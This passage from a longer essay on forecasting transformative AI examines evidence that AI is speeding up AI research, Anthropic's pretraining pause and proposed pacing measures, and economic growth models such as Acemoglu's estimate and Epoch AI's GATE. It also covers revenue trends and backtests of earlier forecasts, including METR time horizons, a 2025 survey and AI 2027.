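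Epoch AI found a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, as well as the steeper trend for those models. The jump is consistent with a temporary gain, but the steeper trend had not yet faded by April 2026. Epoch AI cautions that developers began using more compute to generate answers at about the same time as they expanded reinforcement learning, so these data cannot separate the effects of the two.

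In November 2026, nostalgebraist broke down the trend in Epoch AI's index by company (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). The pace of the leading models roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it also about doubled. Each company had sped up once, so the two doublings did not make the industry four times as fast. Nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's change could not be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

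A combined trend can also speed up when a faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8x in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic at 10x, so much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share. Before extending an industry-wide trend, a forecaster should check whether the individual companies' trends have the same shape.

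Some newer evidence suggests that reinforcement learning is not the only cause. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a graph of pretraining loss published by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. It had been improving much faster over the past year or so. That could reflect more compute, better data or better methods, but an expansion of reinforcement learning would not directly cause it.

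### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI itself is speeding up progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

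METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. That argument is much harder to make when unreleased internal models are included. This is a problem for anyone who extrapolates from public data, since the latest part of the trend may be visible only inside the companies.

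The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Nostalgebraist's account would also explain the gap, because OpenAI's faster pace was already part of the earlier period.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It gives other factors a larger role in late 2025, which leaves room for a delayed gain from reinforcement learning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

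The finding surprised even forecasters who expected rapid progress. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale ($2^{0.8}$). Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and the forecasters mostly blamed the model.

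### What the speed-up would require

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling the pace of progress means speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Kwa's starting rate of 13x a year for effective compute illustrates this. Doubling that rate on a logarithmic scale means growth of $13^2$, or 169x, a year. If physical compute still grows only 2.6x a year, algorithms must improve 65x a year instead of 5x, which is about 2.6 times as fast on the logarithmic scale.

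If algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and experimental compute, and only labour speeds up, then labour must speed up by the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress. Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast, which would require labour to speed up by a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate for late 2026 to roughly 10x. Anthropic's staff reported about 12x.

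The 10x and 12x estimates are close, but this is weak confirmation. Cotra's 10x depends on the assumption that AI labour caused the speed-up, and the 12x comes from employees' own impressions, which nobody has checked against an experiment.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit should go to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli points to the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers had become much more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

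$$L^{0.55} \times R^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour and $R$ is R&D compute. If both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's contribution falls below half.

The argument is reasonable, but the extra compute is inferred from Anthropic's incentives rather than its records. Dividing the credit between compute and AI labour may also understate AI's role. If Anthropic moved chips to its researchers because AI had made them more productive, then without AI neither the productivity gain nor the extra compute would have happened. The division matters to forecasters because the two inputs have different limits. A company can move chips from customers to researchers only until it runs out of chips to move, whereas AI labour can keep improving as the models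 do.

Whether compute growth explains Anthropic's faster pace also affects the forecast of a slowdown after 2028. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, Anthropic's pace could double only if growth in its R&D compute also doubled on a logarithmic scale, from perhaps 4x a year to 16x. If that did not happen, labour matters more than their model allows, and slower compute growth will slow the trend by less than they project. Public evidence does not show how fast Anthropic's experimental compute grew, so a forecaster should run both versions, one with progress tied to compute and one with a substantial contribution from AI labour.

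### When a company slows down on purpose

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety and security, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

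Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. By this estimate, adding six weeks to every forecast date would greatly overstate the delay.

The effect is small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's existing models can still help with that research, and the postponed run can use whatever the researchers discover. If algorithms improve 5x a year, they become about 20% more efficient in six weeks, so a run that starts late can recover part of the lost time.

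Restrictions on research itself have larger effects in the group's model. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day version. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting how much of a company's compute goes to capabilities research.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
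|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit on capabilities research starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the rapid self-improvement that could follow automated research) by a year.

A waiting period can cause a delay longer than the wait, because every new AI model enters research late and the slower research then delays the models that follow. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same AI Futures Project model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays aren't longer because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

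All these estimates come from one family of models, the same one under which METR's result had a chance of under 4%. They are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting how many days each would add. The low estimate for the pretraining delay also depends on the assumption that AI progress comes mostly from research rather than from ever larger training runs. If large runs matter more than that, the true delay could be closer to the full six weeks.

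Even then, the date when any company first reaches a milestone might slip by less. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were two weeks behind Anthropic and did not slow down, a six-week delay at Anthropic would postpone the milestone by at most two weeks.

The postponement could still distort a trend line. With the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, a model released six weeks late and no better than planned would fall about 23% below the line. A forecaster who refitted the trend without knowing about the postponement could mistake the gap for a slowdown in research. The forecaster would do better to keep the old slope until later models show whether the gap closes.

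## Forecasting economic impact

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so forecasting it requires more than forecasting what AI will be able to do. A company with an AI that can do a job may still not use it, because it costs more to run than an employee or because the rest of the work still has to wait for people. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Someone who had predicted the increase in computing power exactly could still have been badly wrong about economic growth.

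### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The calculation uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain to the whole economy from small improvements equals the share of activity they affect multiplied by the average cost saving there.

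Erdil reconstructs the sum. Language models could affect about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages. A study of computer vision found that only 23% of the tasks AI could do were worth automating, and applying that figure leaves 4.6% of all tasks. On those tasks AI saves 30% of the labour cost. Labour is about half of the total cost, so the total falls by 15%, and the same money buys 1/0.85, or 1.176, times as much. The overall gain is

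$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.176 \approx 0.008,$$

or 0.8% over the decade. Multiplying by the 15% saving instead of the 17.6% productivity gain gives 0.69%, which is closer to the published figure.

This is a structural model in form, since each factor is a step between AI and output. But the 20% is based on the language models of the early 2020s, and the calculation holds it fixed. Erdil thinks the result is reasonable for better versions of those models, but he objects that AI will probably learn to do many tasks that were not on the list, as it did between 2016 and 2025.

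Erdil is right about the list of tasks AI can do, but a longer list would not be enough to make AI transformative. If AI could do every task and all of them were worth automating, the same cost saving per task would raise output by 17.6% over ten years, or about 1.6% a year. That would be a large boost for an economy growing at 2%, but not a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The saving on each task has to grow as well. If AI cut the cost of everything by 90%, the same resources would produce ten times as much.

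Acemoglu thinks the estimate may be too high because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, while many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no such measure. METR's results on judgement tasks give this some support. Acemoglu also asks, in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, where the new tasks for people working with generative AI will come from.

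*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a response to Acemoglu by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his empirical choices. Without assuming a radically different technology, they calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with his figure of under 0.1. The inputs are therefore uncertain by a factor of about ten, even before anyone allows for new abilities.

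### From investment to output in GATE

In Epoch AI's GATE model, the list of tasks that AI can automate can grow. A planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research into better hardware and software. The chips and research determine the amount of effective compute, which is split between training AI models and running them.

Training determines which tasks AI can do. In *GATE*, the automated share $f$ starts at 10% by default and then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective training compute, $C$:

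$$f = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\log_{10} C - (36.5 - \Delta)}{\Delta}.$$

AI can do every task at $10^{36.5}$ FLOP. $\Delta$ is the "FLOP gap", the number of orders of magnitude of compute between the point where automation starts to rise and the point where it is complete. If the gap is six, every tenfold increase in compute automates another 15% of tasks. If the gap is three, it automates another 30%, so the change is much more sudden.

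The compute left for running AI supplies "digital workers" for the automated tasks, while people do the others. Digital and human workers use buildings, machines and other capital to produce output. Part of that output pays for more chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

GATE's date for full automation depends mainly on the $10^{36.5}$ FLOP requirement, which Epoch AI took from Cotra's Bio Anchors report. In the model, the largest training run at the start of 2025 was about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude below the requirement. If effective compute grows 13x a year, as in Kwa's starting assumptions, closing that gap takes 9.7 years. This agrees with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which reports that GATE's median settings give full automation in 2034. With the requirement of $10^{32}$ FLOP that Crox used to update Davidson's model, closing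 the gap takes 5.7 years.

The effect on output depends more on how well tasks can replace one another. GATE treats them as complements, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.61. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for the automated share $f$. If people move freely to the remaining tasks, the economy's total labour input can then rise by at most a factor of

$$(1-f)^{-1/(1-\varepsilon)},$$

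where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity. If people cannot change tasks, the exponent is $-\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. Output rises with the 0.65th power of labour when the amount of capital stays the same. The table gives the highest possible output, relative to an economy without automation.

| Share of tasks automated | Default elasticity, workers move | Default elasticity, workers stay | Elasticity of 0.17, workers stay |
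|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1x | 2x | 1.1x |
| 90% | 45x | 10x | 1.3x |
| 99% | 2,000x | 100x | 1.8x |

The lowest elasticity GATE allows is 0.17. At that value, an economy with 99% of its tasks automated produces less than twice as much as before, until people accumulate more capital or the last 1% is automated too. The default elasticity comes from studies of whole economies that had never seen automation on this scale, so it could easily be wrong for a mostly automated one.

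In Epoch AI's model, growth during the period of automation is 2 to 20 times the historical rate of about 3% under a range of settings, or roughly 6% to 60% a year. Investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output long before most of the benefits arrive. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI. That is nearly $20 trillion a year, roughly 20 times actual capital spending on AI in 2026, and Epoch AI calls it unrealistic.

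The planner spends so much because it knows that full automation is coming and counts the benefits to everybody. Real companies don't know when it will come or whether they will survive to profit from it. Users can add uncertainty to the model, or make research seem less rewarding than it is, and either change reduces investment. The model also understates growth by leaving out progress in other technologies, and overstates it by assuming that AI can replace all human labour without robots. In *GATE*, Epoch AI recommends using the results to understand how the economy might behave rather than as precise predictions.

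Forecasters can also use investment to estimate how much growth would justify what companies already spend. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarises a paper that does this for the five largest cloud companies. Their capital spending was about $380 billion in 2025, and the paper projects $1.09 trillion in 2027. In its model, spending on that scale implies average economic growth rising from 2% to 7%. This is evidence of what the companies expect, so it is useful only to the extent that they are good forecasters.

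### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti also treat tasks as complements, and call the ones that hold back the rest "weak links". Using US data, they calculate that the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. The gain came from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity grew at least three percentage points a year faster. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

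They then projected growth in two scenarios. If AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both scenarios, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but the explosion happens only once machines have taken over the last weak-link tasks. Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate until machines can do the vast majority of these tasks.

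Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement over growth largely to economists' belief in such bottlenecks. That can't be the whole explanation, because GATE also includes bottlenecks and still produces growth of up to 60% a year. The speed of automation matters at least as much. Jones and Tonetti base the speed they assume on decades in which engineers built a different machine for each task, whereas Epoch AI expects a single technology to become able to do all of them as compute grows. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), forecasts at least 30%, expecting automation to happen earlier than the scenario allows.

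An economic model can't replace a forecast of AI capability, because the pace of automation is one of its inputs. The theory of weak links is most useful when AI can do most tasks but not all. During that period, the tasks AI still can't do, which may be physical ones, are a better guide to growth than its average ability.

### Extending the revenue line

Revenue is a more direct measure of impact, because customers pay only for AI that they expect to be useful. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the leading AI companies' combined revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1x annually. Revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold to reach $100 trillion, a little less than the world's current output. At 4.1x a year, that would take $\log 5{,}000 / \log 4.1 \approx 6$ years, until around the end of 2031.

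The forecasters gave this extrapolation some weight but pointed out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. This one would have to level off too, unless the economy changed completely. On the 4.1x trend, revenue would reach about $23 trillion in late 2030 and rise by more than $70 trillion the following year. Households and companies could pay that only if AI made them several times richer or they spent almost nothing on anything else. The last two years of the trend therefore depend on the economic transformation it is being used to predict.

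Competition could slow AI revenue growth earlier. If rival companies keep cutting prices, AI can do much more work while revenue rises slowly, and customers get the benefit. Revenue would then understate AI's impact. Chip supply also limits revenue growth, because a company that earns a constant amount per unit of computing power cannot increase its sales faster than it adds computing power for customers.

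Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Extrapolating from the second quarter's growth rate therefore gives a very different forecast date than extrapolating from the third's.

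| Data used | Starting revenue, annualised | Growth per year | Date of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies, late 2025 | $20 billion | 4.1x | End of 2031 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $46 billion | 35x | July 2028 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 4.6x | May 2031 |
| Anthropic, third quarter, growth over the past year | $68 billion | 12x | July 2029 |

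One set of quarterly results moved the date by almost three years. But the slower growth is still slightly faster than the 4.1x in the AI Futures Project's original trend line, so the third quarter is not evidence that the trend has started to slow. It mostly shows that growth in the second quarter was unusually fast. One company's revenue is also a poor substitute for the industry's, since a company can grow by taking customers from its rivals.

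Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic said lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million, and without that loss quarterly growth would have been about 52%. A shortage of chips may have limited sales more. The company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the previous quarter, and mainly blamed computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year deals. It would hardly have paid so much extra if it already had plenty of capacity, but the filing does not show how many customers it had to turn away.

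The AI Futures Project later replaced the simple line with a fit to the Epoch Capabilities Index, as one of the three indicators it blends. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which gives

$$R = R_0 \times 10^{(\text{ECI} - \text{ECI}_0)/15},$$

where $R_0$ and $\text{ECI}_0$ are today's values. An advantage of this version is that revenue slows if a shortage of chips slows capability, and speeds up if AI accelerates research. At 15 ECI points a year it implies tenfold annual growth. The AI Futures Project expected a slowdown and used 5x to 7x instead, because the fit leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power that serves customers.

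Anthropic's third quarter suggests that these omissions matter. The formula converts the company's revenue growth of 144% in the second quarter to a gain of 5.8 ECI points, and its growth of 47% in the third quarter to a gain of 2.5. That would mean progress slowed by more than half, which is implausible because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving unusually fast in the autumn. The formula may still work over several years, but a forecaster should not treat one quarter's revenue as a measurement of capability.

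### AI on paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a measure between a benchmark score and revenue. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

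This supports Erdil's criticism of task lists based on current AI. In October 2025, a cautious forecaster could reasonably have left almost all of these projects off such a list, but 13 months later AI could do about 40% of them.

Extending the trend is harder. If scores follow the S-shaped curve used in item response theory, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months implies about 90% ten months later, in September 2027. But this extrapolation uses only two data points, and the second is the score of a single model. In the same announcement, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The remaining projects may also be difficult in ways that the first two fifths were not.

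Even a 90% success rate would not mean that AI had taken over 90% of freelance work. A client who cannot tell which results are good has to check all of them, and for some projects checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. Freelance projects start with a written brief and end with a finished product, so they are easier to hand over than most jobs. Still, the index measures something closer to economic impact than a coding benchmark does, because someone was willing to pay for every task in it.

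### Nordhaus's tests for a growth explosion

The economist William Nordhaus proposed checking national statistics for signs of an approaching growth explosion. His *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) argues that the central question is how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation. In it, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25, which makes them substitutes. Capital takes a growing share of income, and economic growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

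If the world were on such a path, productivity growth should rise in advance, as should capital's share of income, the ratio of capital to output, and the share of capital that consists of computers and software. Nordhaus found that four of six such predictions failed. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* names capital's share of income as one of the exceptions, though it was rising only modestly. After repeating the tests in 2021, Nordhaus put growth of 20% a year at least a century away, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). That paper also cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who in 2023 gave even odds of explosive growth by the end of this century.

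The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now provides monthly updates of indicators based on these tests. In July 2026 the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

Economists disagree even about whether productivity has sped up. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He argued that output had kept growing while revised figures showed that employers had added only 181,000 jobs all year. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives a lower estimate of 1.9%, based on output and total hours worked, just below the long-run average of 2%. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the pattern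 across industries looks more like companies shedding surplus workers they had kept through 2020 and 2021 than a gain from technology.

The sceptics have the better case for 2025, because a single year of fast output growth and weak hiring is not unusual. But these figures are weak evidence about AI so far, because the two estimates for the same year differ by 0.8 percentage points, as much as the whole gain in Erdil's version of Acemoglu's ten-year forecast. If Acemoglu is right, AI's effect will be too small to see in annual data.

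Productivity may not give much warning of an explosion either. In GATE, investment rises well before output does, and in Jones and Tonetti's model growth accelerates slowly until the last weak links are automated. Ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is therefore compatible with both Acemoglu's forecast and full automation in the early 2030s. The tests on capital should show a change sooner. *The Nightly* cites an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that spending on data centres and related capital produced about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. One would expect this kind of early change before an explosion, but also before an investment bust.

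## How both kinds of AI forecast have scored

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of transformative AI, because their dates are still in the future. But forecasters have made many smaller predictions about benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue in 2025 and 2026, and on the whole these were too low. Nearly all of them came from trends or judgement. Structural models have produced far fewer predictions that we can check so far. The best known, Bio Anchors, badly underestimated algorithmic progress, and most of the later ones forecast milestones that may still be years away.

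### Backtesting the time horizon

A backtest applies a method to the data available at some past date and compares the forecast with what followed. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's time-horizon paper, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and the doubling time at about seven months. Anthropic released that model in late February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 11.4 months later. Extending the trend to the later date gives

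$$50 \times 2^{11.4/7} \approx 155 \text{ minutes},$$

or 2.6 hours. METR's reading for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, 4.7 times as long. At the seven-month pace, AI would have reached 12 hours in about May 2027, so it got there some 15 months early.

The measurement is very uncertain, but the forecast was probably still too low. The 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the low end is twice the forecast. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reanalyses the same data in other ways. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available cuts the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the original estimate by up to 35%, and correcting for errors in the human completion times might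 lower it by about 30%. Applying all three reductions in full would leave about 3.3 hours, which is still above the forecast, and the reductions probably overlap, which would make their combined effect smaller.

METR also enlarged its set of tasks between the two readings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this hardly changed the starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon went from 56 minutes on the old tasks to 60 on the new ones. But GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and an early GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days on the new tasks, down from 165 on the old ones, while the doubling time since 2019 stays at about 196 days. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, allows a cleaner comparison because METR also measured it on the old tasks.

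Kwa and colleagues had also calculated a doubling time of 104 days from 2024 models. They trusted this trend much less because it was based on only a few models. The table extends both trends from a starting value of 50 minutes.

| Model | Forecast, 7-month doubling | Forecast, 104-day doubling | METR's reading | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, old tasks | 2.0 hours | 5.1 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.8–21 hours |
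| Claude Opus 4.6, new tasks | 2.6 hours | 8.4 hours | 12.0 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

On the old tasks, the seven-month forecast was too low by a factor of 2.4 but inside the interval. The 104-day forecast was almost exactly right in November and 30% too low in February. For November 2026, the seven-month trend gives a horizon of less than seven hours, while Faisal puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about a working week.

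Both columns are pure trend extrapolation, so the backtest tests the choice of years to fit more than the method. A forecaster in March 2025 had no good way to know that the faster pace would last. The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's scale does not explain the miss. The models used to fit the original trend had already crossed that stretch, which should have made the trend too steep for later models, but it was too shallow.

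### The 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand a year later, and 421 responded. Epoch AI scored the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About three quarters of the respondents had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. They expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

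Five questions were about benchmarks. Just after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised three of the starting scores, so the table also includes the raised scores.

| Benchmark | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
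| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly perfect. On Cybench, forecasters expected scores to rise by 27 points, but they rose by 47. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected a score 16 points above o3's, but the actual score was only nine points above it. The RE-Bench result is less exact than it looks because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher.

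These forecasts were judgements, though many respondents started from a trend. A few dozen explained their reasoning, which suggests why some forecasts that departed from the trend were wrong. On Cybench, some respondents thought the remaining tasks would be hard, and others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores that might suggest dangerous hacking ability. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores near 70% were on the steep part of an S-shaped curve and would soon approach 90%. Epoch AI could not fully explain why this reasonable-sounding argument failed.

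Forecasts of real-world outcomes were less accurate than forecasts of benchmark scores. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a months-old starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. But even from $6.4 billion, growth of 3x a year, the top of what many respondents assumed, would have produced only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8x. Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

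The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% to a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. A common measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Here it is

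$$\frac{0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.70^2}{3} \approx 0.26,$$

slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to establish that these forecasters had no skill, but their success on benchmarks clearly did not carry over to the weapons question.

Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected this later, so the scores do not validate either group's dates for advanced AI. Two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark results and still differ by decades on transformative AI because they disagree about what those results mean for real work.

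### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress from mid-2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. It contains dozens of checkable figures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares these figures with what happened and expresses each result as a pace. A pace of 50% means events moved half as fast as the scenario predicted.

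In February 2026 they estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The estimate depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category first gave 58% to 66%, the range they preferred, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. If progress continued at 65%, the scenario's run from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

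The scenario draws on models, trends and its writers' judgement, and some of its predictions were more accurate than others. Growth in compute, the part closest to a projection of fundamentals, was mostly on pace, although the forecasters doubted that anyone had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The scenario missed most clearly on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025 when the best actual score was 74.5%.

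The score for the time horizon depends on which forecast is graded. The 80% horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, so the model looks accurate. But it was moving at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error and looks much too fast. The score for coding uplift is also hard to interpret, because it partly grades the forecasters' own earlier measurement. Uplift fell behind the forecast mainly because they later decided it had been lower at the start of the scenario than they had thought.

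In August, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. They did so partly because of new data, but they had also dropped two sets of predictions from their grading: the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor one for SWE-bench Verified, and the compute predictions for late 2025. The rise from 65% is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%.

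Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR was right about Anthropic, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can lag a forecast on the quantities that are easy to grade while running ahead of it on the one that matters most for what happens next. The scenario described the course its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast, so they should have expected progress to lag it somewhat.

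Their adjustments to their own models are even harder to score. Lifland had predicted the superhuman coder for 2030 when the older model's output was December 2028, and in August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected a still more capable system, the Superhuman AI Researcher, to arrive in 2027, which made the older model's date look more accurate than his. Neither date for the superhuman coder has been tested.

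### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the end of 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had come third in the 2025 survey, although her revenue forecast of $17 billion was only a little over half the actual figure. Her median forecast for METR's 50% horizon was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

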